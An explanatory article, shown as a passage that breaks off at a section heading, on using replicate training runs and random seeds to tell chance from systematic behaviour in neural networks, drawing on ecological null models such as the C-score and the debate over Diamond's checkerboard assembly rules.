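# Replicate training runs and null models: telling chance from systematic structure in model behaviour

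## Training runs, random seeds and the problem of a single model

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, and chance affects the learning at several points. Two networks with the same design and training data therefore become different models. They usually reach similar average scores, but they can give different answers to individual questions and show different patterns of behaviour. Researchers study these differences by training the same network several times and comparing the results.

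When a developer trains one model and finds something odd in its behaviour, repeating the training can help show whether the oddity arose by chance. If a second run produces it too, the cause lies somewhere in what the developer chose, and later models built the same way will probably have the same oddity. If it doesn't, the behaviour was an accident of one run, and any explanation based on the data or method would mistake chance for a systematic effect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the company launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Those figures can't show whether another run of GPT-5.1's training would have led to the same habit.

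Ecologists can seldom rerun the history of an island, so they have long compared the patterns they observe with null models, which are randomised versions of their data. Developers of neural networks can in principle repeat a model's training.

### What a training run does

A network passes its input through layers of simple units. The connections between units have numerical strengths, called weights, which training adjusts. The training program gives the network a small batch of examples, measures the error in its output, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small language models this way, each for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

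A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. Each run in the *PolyPythias* collection has 154 checkpoints. All the checkpoints in a run come from the same starting point and the same ordering of the data, so they record how a single model developed and cannot be treated as 154 independent models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training a large language model. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large and varied body of data, typically by predicting the next token of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and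 a reward signal scores them.

A *training recipe* is everything the developer chooses before training (the data, architecture, objective and settings) except the random seed. A *training run* carries out a recipe once and produces one model. The *random seed* is the number that initializes the program's random number generators, which usually set the initial weights and the data order. *Replicate runs* are several runs of one recipe that differ only in the seed or in uncontrolled hardware effects, and *run-to-run variance* is the variance of a measured quantity across them.

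Large models almost never have replicates because training them costs too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in language-model testing, treats repeated training with new seeds as too expensive at large scale and proposes using the variation in scores among the last few checkpoints of one run instead. This is cheap and useful, but it measures only how much one model's scores vary near the end of training, and another run might have produced a very different model.

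### Where randomness enters

A network's weights start as random numbers, and these starting values can affect the result of training. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight training runs of a language model that used the same ordinary recipe and differed only in initial weights and data order. Five converged to a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A developer who could afford only one run would have had a three in eight chance of a failure, and might well have blamed the recipe.

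Data order matters because each batch updates the weights left by the previous batches. Sometimes a new seed also changes the training sequences themselves. The code behind *PolyPythias* shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each run trains on sequences that no other run contains. Many training recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each step to keep the network from depending too heavily on any of them.

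In fine-tuning, every replicate can start from the same base model, which removes the initial weights as a source of difference, but the results can still vary a lot. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech-recognition models, retrained four of its seeds without dropout and still found 78% of the original spread on its main measure. Data order probably caused most of the remaining spread, although the experiment did not control for hardware effects.

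Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, the answers the model samples during training. When a lucky answer earns a reward, similar answers become more likely in later samples. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used reinforcement learning to shape an image that accompanies a small model's prompts. The seed changed only the order of the prompts and the sampled answers. On one task, ToolMind, three runs diverged after about 100 steps and ended at 69.8%, 87.0% and 78.6% accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the three seeds finished within three points of one another.

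Even two runs with the same seed can differ. Computer chips round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and processors working in parallel do not always finish in the same order. Training can amplify these tiny differences. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, cite a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent may lead to a substantially different model. Researchers can isolate the hardware effect by repeating the run with the same seed.

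The effects of varying the initial weights and the data order overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with both varying, five with only the initial weights varying and five with only the data order varying. The spread in the final loss, the error that training minimises, was 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 respectively. If the two sources had contributed independently, their combined spread would have been about 0.0105. Five runs of each kind are too few to rank the sources, but the results fit the idea that almost any small disturbance is enough to make a run diverge from the others.

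What a seed controls also depends on the code. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled initial weights and dropout but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs went through the examples in the same order. The reported variation is therefore probably too small, though perhaps not by much, given how much the sources of variation overlap. According to the paper, correcting this would widen the spread only modestly.

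Chance also affects a model's answers after training. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws at random from those probabilities, so one model can answer the same prompt in several ways. The probabilities themselves can also change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured shifts in them when the same trained model ran on different chips or with different batch sizes. All of this variation occurs within a single model. An odd reply that appears once in ten attempts may reflect a steady one-in-ten tendency of one set of weights, and only repeated sampling from that model can show this.

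### Claims about a model and claims about a recipe

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), a release of 25 replicate runs of the language model BERT, distinguishes the "artifact" that an experiment tests from the "procedure" that produced it. A finding about one trained model applies to that artifact, and is little evidence that the procedure generally produces models that behave the same way.

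Evaluations before release mostly need to support claims about one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations with identical weights, says that the company takes snapshots at various points in training and that its evaluations cover the final ones unless otherwise stated. Those are the right snapshots to study for a release decision, because the public will use those weights and the risk does not depend on how a model from another run of the same training would have behaved.

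Reusing a safety report's argument for a new model generation is a bigger extrapolation than applying it to a replicate run, because the training recipe has changed as well. According to the same document, the core case in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered earlier models, largely still applies to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did retest parts of that case and found, among other things, that Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as the older Claude Mythos Preview on one test of covert capabilities. If a property already varies between replicates, an earlier model's test results are weak evidence about its successor, and the successor needs its own tests.

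Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a training recipe, or about something broader. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows terms from older sciences to distinguish idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for generalisations. Trott suggests that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, is arguably nomothetic in its aims, although its experiments necessarily examine particular models. Nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be. Replicate runs of one recipe are about the simplest population to study, and a mechanism that doesn't recur even across those runs is unlikely to hold more generally.

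How much a single run can mislead depends on what is measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, added one control run, which gave it three seeds of the same recipe. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across the three, more than many of the effects being interpreted, and five conclusions already written down no longer held. The three models hardly differed on other measures. All of them reasoned in Greek every time, and their average reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words.

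*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, defends using a single seed in some cases. Its example is a measurement that varied little between prompts and barely moved when the researchers changed the sampling settings, from which the guide infers that variation between seeds must be small too. It does not extend this defence to claims that one training method beats another, or that training is stable. Even the narrower inference looks doubtful as a general rule. Low variation within one run shows that the researcher has measured that model well, but another run may produce a different model whose measurements vary just as little. Seeds that agree on one test may also disagree on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the highest and lowest word error rates across six seeds differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, and by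 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings.

### Reading five replicate scores

Suppose a developer runs one training recipe five times and records the percentage of test prompts that set off some odd behaviour in each model: 4, 6, 5, 3 and 7. The mean is 5. The scores differ from the mean by −1, 1, 0, −2 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives the variance, 10/4 = 2.5. Its square root, about 1.6, is the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the mean. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a single run as one sample from a distribution, and the distribution as the thing to study. A single run gives no information about the spread of that distribution, and the variance formula would divide by zero.

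Now the developer removes a data set that might be the cause, trains one new model, and gets 2%. The *null hypothesis* is that the removal made no difference and the new model is a sixth draw from the old distribution. If so, each of the six models was equally likely to have the lowest score, and the probability that the new one would have it is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

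By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis at a p-value of 0.05 or less. By this ranking argument, one new model can reach that level only when compared with at least nineteen replicates of the old recipe. Tests that assume a bell-shaped distribution can need fewer replicates, but the assumption is risky. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and often found distributions of other shapes.

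The developer makes a *false positive*, or Type I error, by concluding that the data set caused the behaviour when removing it changed nothing, and a *false negative*, or Type II error, by dismissing a real reduction as noise. A strict threshold makes false positives less likely, but with so few runs it makes false negatives common.

### Two senses of "systematic"

A behaviour can be systematic because it is *common to runs of a recipe*, meaning that it comes back when the model is retrained with new seeds, or because *a named feature of the recipe causes it*, meaning that it disappears or weakens when that feature alone is changed. Replicate runs test whether a behaviour is common to runs, but they cannot identify its cause because they share every feature of the recipe. The three models that always reasoned in Greek had the same training examples, starting model and settings, so their agreement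 does not show which of these caused the behaviour.

A known cause may not produce its effect in every run. For example, a data set might raise the chance of a habit from one run in twenty to one in four. The data set would then be a cause of the habit, even though most replicates would not show it.

Without using replicate runs, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI's audit found that in 76.2% of the data sets, the signal tended to score answers containing creature words above other answers to the same problem. During training, mentions also rose without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting that rewarded it.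 The company then removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But the models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 were successive products rather than replicates, and OpenAI reported no pair of runs that differed only in the suspect reward. The case for the reward as a cause is strong, but it remains unclear how much of the habit it accounts for and how often a run without it would have developed the habit anyway.

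## How ecologists use null models

Ecologists test whether competition shaped the bird life of an archipelago by shuffling the data in a way that removes the effect of competition and looking at what pattern remains. A mistake about a simple ratio showed why this is needed.

### The species-to-genus ratio

Species in the same genus are closely related and tend to need similar food and habitats, so many naturalists since Darwin have expected them to compete strongly. If they do, a small area should have trouble supporting several of them. In 1946 the ecologist Charles Elton examined 49 animal communities and 27 plant communities, found fewer species per genus in them than in larger regions, and took the low ratio as a sign of competition.

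A low ratio does not show this by itself, because a smaller sample from a larger group will have fewer species per genus as a matter of arithmetic. Williams (1947) made this point in *The generic relations of species in small ecological communities*.

A small example shows why. Suppose a mainland has six species, two in each of three genera, so its species-to-genus ratio is 2. Suppose also that an island gets its species by a random draw of different species from these six. An island with one species always has a ratio of 1. If it has two, there is a one-in-five chance that they share a genus, because only one of the five species left after the first draw belongs to the same genus as the first. The ratio is 2 if they share a genus and 1 if they don't, so the average over all possible draws is 1/5 × 2 + 4/5 × 1 = 1.2. The same reasoning gives the averages for islands with more species.

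| Species drawn | Average number of species per genus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 2.00 |

Slips of paper don't compete. The ratio falls because a small draw seldom picks up both members of a genus. Now suppose a real island has three species from two genera, a ratio of 1.5. Compared with the mainland's 2, this looks like competition, but three species drawn at random average only 1.3, so the island has slightly *more* close relatives than chance would give it. (One such island would prove little either way, since six in ten random draws of three species also come out at 1.5.)

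Real islands resembled this one. In 1970, Daniel Simberloff found that island communities usually had slightly more species per genus than expected by chance. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, suggests that species of the same genus may be similar in their ability to reach islands and in their needs once there. According to the review, the botanist Maillefer had worked out the expected number of genera with a shuffled deck of cards as early as 1929, but ecologists ignored this work and Williams's for decades.

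Simberloff's result is evidence against treating a low ratio as a sign of competition, but it doesn't show that competition was absent. The random draws gave every species the same chance of colonising. If related species travel equally well and also compete, one effect raises the ratio and the other lowers it, and the data show only the net result.

### What a null model keeps and what it shuffles

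The standard definition of a null model comes from a 1996 book by Nicholas Gotelli and Gary Graves, which Gotelli and McGill quote in *Null versus neutral models*. A null model generates patterns by shuffling ecological data or sampling at random from a distribution. It holds some elements of the data constant and lets others vary by chance, to produce the pattern "expected in the absence of a particular ecological mechanism".

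In the example with the slips of paper, the null model holds fixed the number of species on the island and the mainland list with its division into genera. It varies which species live on the island and leaves out any influence of kinship on which species end up together. A feature that the null model holds fixed is called a *constraint*.

Gotelli argues that the null hypothesis is only that a community is random with respect to the mechanism being tested. Critics of null models have sometimes taken it to be that nature has no structure, which would be absurd and pointless to reject. A null model can keep all the structure that doesn't come from the mechanism being tested. For example, a null model for island birds can keep common species common, rare species rare and large islands rich in species, as long as the shuffling removes the effect of one species on another.

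This limits what either test result can show. When shuffled data reproduce the pattern, the pattern is not evidence for the mechanism, although the mechanism may still be at work. When the real data differ from the shuffled data, something that the shuffling removed probably matters. That is evidence for the suspected mechanism, but the shuffling may have removed other things too. The random draws, for example, removed both competition and the shared travelling ability of relatives.

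### Diamond's checkerboards

The best-known dispute over null models concerns a table called a *presence-absence matrix*. Each row stands for a species and each column for a site, often an island. A cell contains 1 if the species lives at the site and 0 if it doesn't. Row totals give the number of sites each species occupies, and column totals give the number of species at each site.

In 1975 Jared Diamond published a study of the birds of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, and derived seven "assembly rules" from it. One rule was that some pairs of species never coexist. Diamond drew particular attention to *checkerboards*, in which islands across an archipelago have one or the other of two similar species but never both. Diamond attributed this pattern to competition, arguing that whichever species held an island kept the other out.

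Edward Connor and Simberloff replied in 1979 that Diamond had not worked out how many checkerboards to expect without competition. The number can be large. Two species that each occupy two of ten islands, independently of each other, have a 62% chance of sharing none. Vanuatu has 56 bird species, which make 1,540 pairs that could form a checkerboard by chance.

Connor and Simberloff had a computer distribute species over islands at random, under three constraints. Each species had to occupy as many islands as it really did, and each island had to hold as many species as it really held. A species could be placed only on islands whose total number of species fell within the range found on the islands it really occupied. Many real distributions looked much like the random ones, and Connor and Simberloff concluded that nobody could infer assembly rules from such patterns. They also objected that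 some of Diamond's rules were true by definition.

The argument went on for more than twenty years, partly over whether the null models' constraints hid the effects of competition. Much of it concerned repeated analyses of a few bird matrices.

### The randomisation test, step by step

Ecologists on both sides needed a procedure that others could repeat. Gotelli (2000), in *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns*, sets it out in seven steps:

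1. Turn the theory into a prediction about the matrix. For competition, the usual prediction is that species share fewer sites than they would if each colonised independently.
2. Choose an index, a single number that measures the predicted pattern.
3. Calculate the index for the real matrix.
4. Randomise the matrix under the chosen constraints and calculate the index again.
5. Repeat the fourth step many times, typically 1,000, to build up a distribution.
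6. Find the proportion of randomised matrices whose index is at least as extreme as the real one. This is the p-value.
7. Decide what the result means for the theory.

For some ecologists the last step has been the most controversial, and Gotelli's paper leaves it aside.

Stone and Roberts (1990) introduced the *C-score*, a widely used index, in *The checkerboard score and species distributions* to measure how much species avoid each other. It can be calculated by hand for four species on four islands.

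| | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Species B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Species C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Species D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For any two species *i* and *j*, let *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ be the numbers of islands they occupy and *S* the number they share. The score for the pair is

(*r*ᵢ − *S*) × (*r*ⱼ − *S*).

The first bracket is the number of islands where *i* lives without *j*, and the second is the number where *j* lives without *i*. Each pairing of an island from the first group with one from the second makes a small checkerboard, so the product is the number of checkerboards the two species form. Species A and C share no islands, so they score (2 − 0) × (2 − 0) = 4. Species A and B share both their islands, so they score (2 − 2) × (2 − 2) = 0. Of the six pairs, four score 4 and two score 0. The C-score is the average over all pairs,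 16/6, or about 2.67.

Whether 2.67 is high depends on the scores of the other possible arrangements. Suppose the null model picks at random among the matrices that keep every row and column total at 2. Stone and Roberts listed all 90 such matrices and found that 18 have a C-score of 2.67 and the other 72 have a score of 2.00. No arrangement is more segregated than the one in the table, but 18 of the 90 match its score, which gives a p-value of 0.20. With so few species and islands, even the most segregated arrangement cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

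Ecologists also report how far the real value lies from the random ones. The *standardised effect size* is the observed index minus the mean of the simulated indices, divided by their standard deviation. Across the 90 matrices, the mean is 2.13 and the standard deviation is 0.27, which gives an effect size of (2.67 − 2.13)/0.27, or 2.0. Dividing by the standard deviation puts results from matrices of different sizes on one scale, so researchers can compare or average them.

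A common rule of thumb treats an effect size above 2 or below −2 as significant at the 0.05 level. The small matrix's effect size is right at that boundary, but its p-value is 0.20, because the rule assumes a bell-shaped distribution and the matrix's C-score can take only two values. EcoSim also warns of this problem and recommends reporting the p-value counted directly from the simulation.

Connor and Simberloff had treated matrices as the same if relabelling the species and islands could turn one into the other. By that standard, the 90 matrices fall into two kinds, and giving the two kinds equal weight would raise the p-value from 0.20 to 0.50. Stone and Roberts argued that this was a mistake. If named species colonise named islands independently, each of the 90 matrices is equally likely, so the less segregated kind should occur four times as often as the other.

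### Larger matrices

A real archipelago has too many possible matrices to list, so researchers sample them. A common method is to find two species and two islands that form a small checkerboard, where each island has one of the two species but not the other, and then swap the two species. Each species still occupies the same number of islands, and each island still has the same number of species. After many swaps, little else of the original pattern remains.

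Stone and Roberts applied the C-score to the Vanuatu birds, 56 species on 28 islands. Connor and Simberloff had reported that the same data matched chance very closely (a p-value between 0.90 and 0.95). Stone and Roberts kept all three of the earlier constraints, although they suspected that these constraints hid some of the effects of competition. The real matrix scored 9.53. A thousand random matrices averaged 9.128, with a standard deviation of 0.072 and a maximum of 9.409. The standardised effect size is about 5.6.

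Since both analyses used the same birds and the same constraints, the disagreement came from the later steps of the test. Connor and Simberloff had compared real and expected counts with a chi-square test, which requires independent counts, but Stone and Roberts showed that the counts were far from independent. Simulating the distribution of the index avoids this problem because any dependence among the real matrix's counts is also present in the simulated ones.

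Simulation also has a weakness. Stone and Roberts acknowledged that nobody had proved their methods drew fairly from all the permitted matrices. They therefore generated the random matrices both by swapping and by filling an empty table. For Vanuatu, the two methods agreed closely. For the bats of the Antilles, where the pattern was weaker, 2.0% of the matrices from one method and 3.7% from the other were as segregated as the real one. Both figures are below 5%, but for a somewhat weaker pattern, the figure could have been below 5% with one method and above it with the other.

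Their other check did not require a fair sample. They made random swaps in the real Vanuatu matrix, recorded the new C-score, and repeated this a thousand times, starting from the real matrix each time. Ten swaps lowered the score from 9.53 to an average of 9.40, and only nine of the thousand altered matrices scored as high as the original. After a hundred swaps the average was 9.12, close to the level of the fully random matrices. The real arrangement was therefore unusually segregated even compared with matrices only a few swaps away from it.

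The choice of index can also change the answer. EcoSim tests a matrix of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands, holding the row and column totals fixed. The C-score is 3.79, against an average of 2.76 in the random matrices, none of which scored as high. The standardised effect size is 7.47. But the number of perfect checkerboards, pairs of species that never share an island, is 91, close to the random average of 89.33 (p = 0.251). The finches share fewer islands than expected by chance, but this isn't explained by the complete exclusion between pairs that Diamond had emphasised.

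### Between statistical tests and mechanistic models

Gotelli and Ulrich's *Statistical challenges in null model analysis* places null models midway between textbook statistical tests and mechanistic models. Textbook tests, such as the t-test, compare a result with a distribution derived mathematically from assumptions like independence and bell-shaped variation. No such distribution exists for most patterns in a presence-absence matrix, so ecologists make one by shuffling the matrix. Mechanistic models generate patterns from explicit processes such as birth, death and migration.

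Neutral theory is a mechanistic model that people often confuse with a null model. In Stephen Hubbell's 2001 version, individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing, dying, migrating and giving rise to a new species. Some species become common and others die out purely through random births and deaths. Because the theory leaves out differences between species, it looks like a natural null model for testing whether those differences matter.

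Gotelli and McGill accept that neutral theory can serve as a null model but see practical obstacles. A researcher can usually get a null model's constraints by adding up the rows and columns of the data. Neutral theory instead requires the size of the local community, the size of the wider population that supplies its migrants, a migration rate and the rate at which new species form. Ecologists can almost never measure the two rates, so they usually choose the values that best fit the data they are testing, which makes the theory harder to reject if it is false. In a rare attempt to estimate some of the quantities independently, Robert Ricklefs found that the theory then implied that an average tropical tree species would die out after only nine generations, which most ecologists would consider impossibly short.

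Some changes in DNA leave the resulting protein unaltered, and geneticists can measure how fast these accumulate to get a baseline for change without natural selection. They can then look for faster change elsewhere in the same genes. According to Gotelli and McGill, ecology has no comparable way to measure how much communities drift by chance.

Neutral theory also removes more structure than a typical null model does. Shuffling a matrix while keeping its row totals preserves how widespread each species is, which may reflect real differences in how species live. Under neutral theory, some species can become more widespread than others only by chance. Rejecting neutral theory may therefore mean only that species differ in some way, while rejecting the null model suggests a pattern in how they are arranged across sites.

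A null model is simple, but it doesn't describe any particular history. The swaps that randomise the Vanuatu matrix show which arrangements are compatible with its totals. They don't represent birds flying between islands, and they don't show what processes produced the totals.

### A test on 96 communities

By 2000 ecologists had a workable test, but they had applied it consistently to few data sets, and many had based general claims on a single matrix. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species co-occurrence*, ran the same analysis on 96 published matrices. The sites ranged from quarter-square-metre plots in old fields to large oceanic islands, and the organisms included birds, mammals, reptiles, fish, ants and plants. The people who collected the data were mostly compiling species lists, not studying competition, so they were unlikely to have favoured communities where competition was strong.

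For each matrix, Gotelli and McCabe generated 1,000 random versions with the same row and column totals. They then calculated standardised effect sizes for three indices. Diamond's rules predict a higher C-score, more species pairs that never occur together, and fewer distinct species combinations than expected by chance. If only chance operated within the constraints, the effect sizes should average zero.

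| Index | Diamond's prediction | Mean standardised effect size |
|---|---|---|
| C-score | above 0 | 2.63 |
| Pairs that never share a site | above 0 | 1.25 |
| Distinct species combinations | below 0 | −0.63 |

All three averages lie on the predicted side of zero, each with a p-value below 0.001, but the effects vary considerably in size. Chance often produces values as far from zero as 1.25 or −0.63 for a single matrix, so a typical community on its own would not have looked unusual on those two indices. The pattern became clear only when Gotelli and McCabe combined many communities, which helps explain why arguments over individual archipelagos had lasted so long.

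An earlier survey by Dolph Schluter in 1984 had found that species occurred together about as often as chance predicts, or slightly more. Gotelli and McCabe trace the difference partly to Schluter's index, which measures how much the number of species varies from site to site and does not directly record which species live together. Schluter's null model also treated all sites as equally suitable. If some sites are good for most species and others are bad, species will tend to gather at the good ones, which can mask any tendency to avoid each other.

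Segregation was stronger among plants and warm-blooded animals than among most cold-blooded animals. Ants were an exception and resembled the warm-blooded groups, though the survey included only three ant matrices. Competition could explain some of this, since warm-blooded animals need a lot of energy and ecologists widely believe that ants compete intensely. But the groups also differed in how thoroughly researchers had sampled them and how researchers had decided which species to list together. The location and size of the sites made no detectable difference.

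Gotelli and McCabe consider it settled that species in most natural communities occur together less often than chance predicts, but they do not think this confirms that competition is the cause. In the matrix of four species on four islands, suppose islands 1 and 2 are wet and islands 3 and 4 are dry, and that species A and B can live only in wet places and C and D only in dry ones. The matrix would be as segregated as possible, even though no species had driven out another. Ecologists call this a habitat checkerboard, and fixing the row and column totals does not rule it out.

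History can leave the same pattern, since when one ancestral species splits into two on separate islands, the descendants may never have met. The explanations can also overlap. Competition in the distant past, for example, may be why one species now prefers wet islands and another dry ones. A table of presences and absences isn't enough to separate the explanations, because it doesn't show which habitats each island offers, which ones each species uses or how the species are related.

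## Why the choice of constraints decides what a null model finds

Gotelli and McCabe's survey of 96 communities held the row and column totals of every matrix fixed. With other constraints, some of the same matrices might have looked random, or as if species tended to live together. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about which constraints are right, and much of the argument is about whether competition helped to produce the totals.

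### Nine ways to shuffle a matrix

Suppose one species occupies six sites and another two. A null model can keep each species' row total *fixed* at its observed value, so the two species have six and two sites in every random matrix. It can make each species' chance of filling a cell *proportional* to its observed total, so they have six and two on average, but their totals vary from one matrix to the next. Or it can treat species as *equiprobable*, giving each the same chance of filling a cell, which erases the difference between common and rare species and leaves these two with about four sites each.

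Gotelli applied the same three options to the column totals of the sites, which gave nine algorithms, SIM1 to SIM9. SIM1 lets both row and column totals vary and scatters the 1s over the whole table, while SIM9 keeps both sets of totals fixed.

Fixing both totals takes some care, because moving a 1 along its row changes two column totals. The swaps that randomised the Vanuatu matrix get round this by reversing a small checkerboard:

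| | Island 1, before | Island 2, before | Island 1, after | Island 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows and columns need not be adjacent in the full matrix. Gotelli made 1,000 such swaps to move the matrix far from its original arrangement, then recorded it after every further swap.

Swapping can favour some matrices over others. Each small checkerboard in a matrix allows one swap, and the C-score counts these same checkerboards. If a program always picks at random among the available swaps, it will visit each matrix in proportion to its number of checkerboards, and so will visit segregated matrices too often. In the earlier example of four species on four islands, 18 of the 90 possible matrices contain 16 small checkerboards each, and the other 72 contain 12. The segregated matrices make up 20% of the total but would turn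 up in (18 × 16)/(18 × 16 + 72 × 12) = 25% of draws, which would raise the p-value from 0.20 to 0.25.

One way to correct the bias is to choose two rows and two columns at random and, if they don't form a checkerboard, record the current matrix again. The bias may hardly matter in large matrices. If random C-scores vary as little as they did for the Vanuatu birds, the bias changes their average by less than 0.001. But Gotelli and Ulrich warn that not all published algorithms that preserve row and column totals sample the possible matrices with equal probability.

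### False positives and missed patterns

Gotelli compared the nine algorithms by combining each with four indices: the C-score, the number of species pairs that never share a site, the number of distinct species combinations, and Schluter's variance ratio. The variance ratio depends only on the row and column totals, so SIM9 cannot test it.

The first trial tested for false positives. Gotelli made random matrices in four ways, using the dimensions and totals of the West Indian finch matrix, which has 55 occurrences. One method placed all 55 occurrences at random in the table. The other three kept each species' total and chose its islands at random, with probabilities that were equal, proportional to the number of species on each island, or proportional to the logarithm of the island's area. Gotelli tested each combination of algorithm and index on 100 random matrices. With a 5% threshold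 at each end of the distribution, a sound test should have rejected about ten of them.

The table gives the percentage rejected, averaged over the indices and the four kinds of random matrix.

| | Sites equiprobable | Sites proportional | Column totals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Species equiprobable** | SIM1: 49% | SIM6: 43% | SIM3: 70% |
| **Species proportional** | SIM7: 43% | SIM8: 40% | SIM5: 57% |
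| **Row totals fixed** | SIM2: 6% | SIM4: 14% | SIM9: 6% |

On average across the indices, the three algorithms that fix row totals did far better than the other six, and the treatment of column totals mattered much less. Some results differed between indices. With SIM4, Gotelli rejected the null hypothesis for 27% of the random matrices when he used the C-score, but for only 2% when he used the number of species combinations.

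Row totals matter so much because the C-score depends on how common species are as well as on whether they avoid each other. Two species that never share an island score 3 × 3 = 9 if each occupies three islands, but only 5 × 1 = 5 if one occupies five and the other occupies one. An algorithm that evens out the row totals therefore raises the expected score. The score of a real matrix with a few common species and many rare ones will then look too low.

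Gotelli also checked whether the tests missed patterns that were present. Diamond and Michael Gilpin had published two artificial matrices, each with 20 species and 20 sites, as examples of patterns that a good test should detect. Nearly every combination of algorithm and index detected both, so the matrices were too easy to separate good tests from bad ones. Gotelli therefore added noise to the more extreme matrix, in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never occur at the same site. He swapped the contents of two randomly chosen cells in every row, tested the matrix again, and repeated this until little of the original arrangement could remain.

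Ideally, the result would stay significant until about half the matrix was scrambled and then lose significance. The C-score with both totals fixed came closest. The number of species pairs that never occur together and the number of species combinations often lost significance almost at once, since moving a single occurrence can break a perfect checkerboard. Some other tests still gave a significant result after the scrambling had destroyed the pattern.

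### Finches and ants under different null models

Gotelli tested the real finch matrix and a matrix of ants from an open field in Virginia against all nine algorithms. The ants came from 25 small pitfall traps, set in a grid five metres on each side and left open for 48 hours. The table shows the average random C-score for four of the algorithms. The figure in brackets is the proportion of random matrices that scored at least as high as the real one.

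| Null model | Finches (observed 3.79) | Ants (observed 2.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Both totals free (SIM1) | 7.21 (1.000) | 3.31 (0.993) |
| Row totals fixed, sites equiprobable (SIM2) | 2.93 (<0.001) | 2.15 (0.682) |
| Row totals fixed, sites proportional (SIM4) | 2.52 (<0.001) | 1.67 (0.007) |
| Both totals fixed (SIM9) | 2.75 (<0.001) | 2.00 (0.199) |

The finches are strongly segregated compared with matrices that have the same totals, but they look strongly aggregated compared with fully random matrices, as if the species sought out the same islands. This apparent aggregation reflects the uneven row totals, since some of these finches live on a single island and others are widespread.

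Full randomisation gives contradictory answers about the finches. It produces an average of 71 pairs of species that never share an island, against 91 in the real matrix, so the finches look segregated by this index. Uneven row totals can explain this result too. A species found on only one island is unlikely to share it with any particular other species, so it adds to the number of pairs that never share an island, but such pairs have low C-scores.

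The finches formed fewer distinct combinations of species than expected by chance under all nine algorithms, despite their different constraints. The 19 islands have only ten combinations, while the averages for the randomised data ranged from 15 to 19, with a p-value of 0.002 or less each time. A result that holds under such different assumptions deserves more confidence than one that appears only under a particular null model.

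For the ants, the C-score was significantly high only with SIM4. Thirteen of the 25 traps caught nothing, and SIM4 makes a trap's chance of receiving a species proportional to the number of species it really caught, so the empty traps stay empty in every random matrix. The simulated species are therefore limited to the other twelve traps and share them more often, which makes the real ants look segregated by comparison. SIM4 would be reasonable if the empty traps had been in places where ants couldn't live. Gotelli thought SIM2 more suitable, because the traps were identical and stood in one small field. With SIM2, none of the four indices showed a significant pattern.

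Gotelli advised matching the constraints to the way the data were collected, using SIM9 for lists of species on islands that differ greatly in size and SIM2 for equal samples from uniform habitat. Gotelli also recommended trying several null models to see which assumption changes the result. Comparing models in this way exposed the problem of the empty traps, but it also gives researchers many chances to find a test that supports what they already believe, a danger Gotelli acknowledges. Reporting every test would at least let readers see how much the conclusion depended on the choice of model.

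### When the totals already reflect competition

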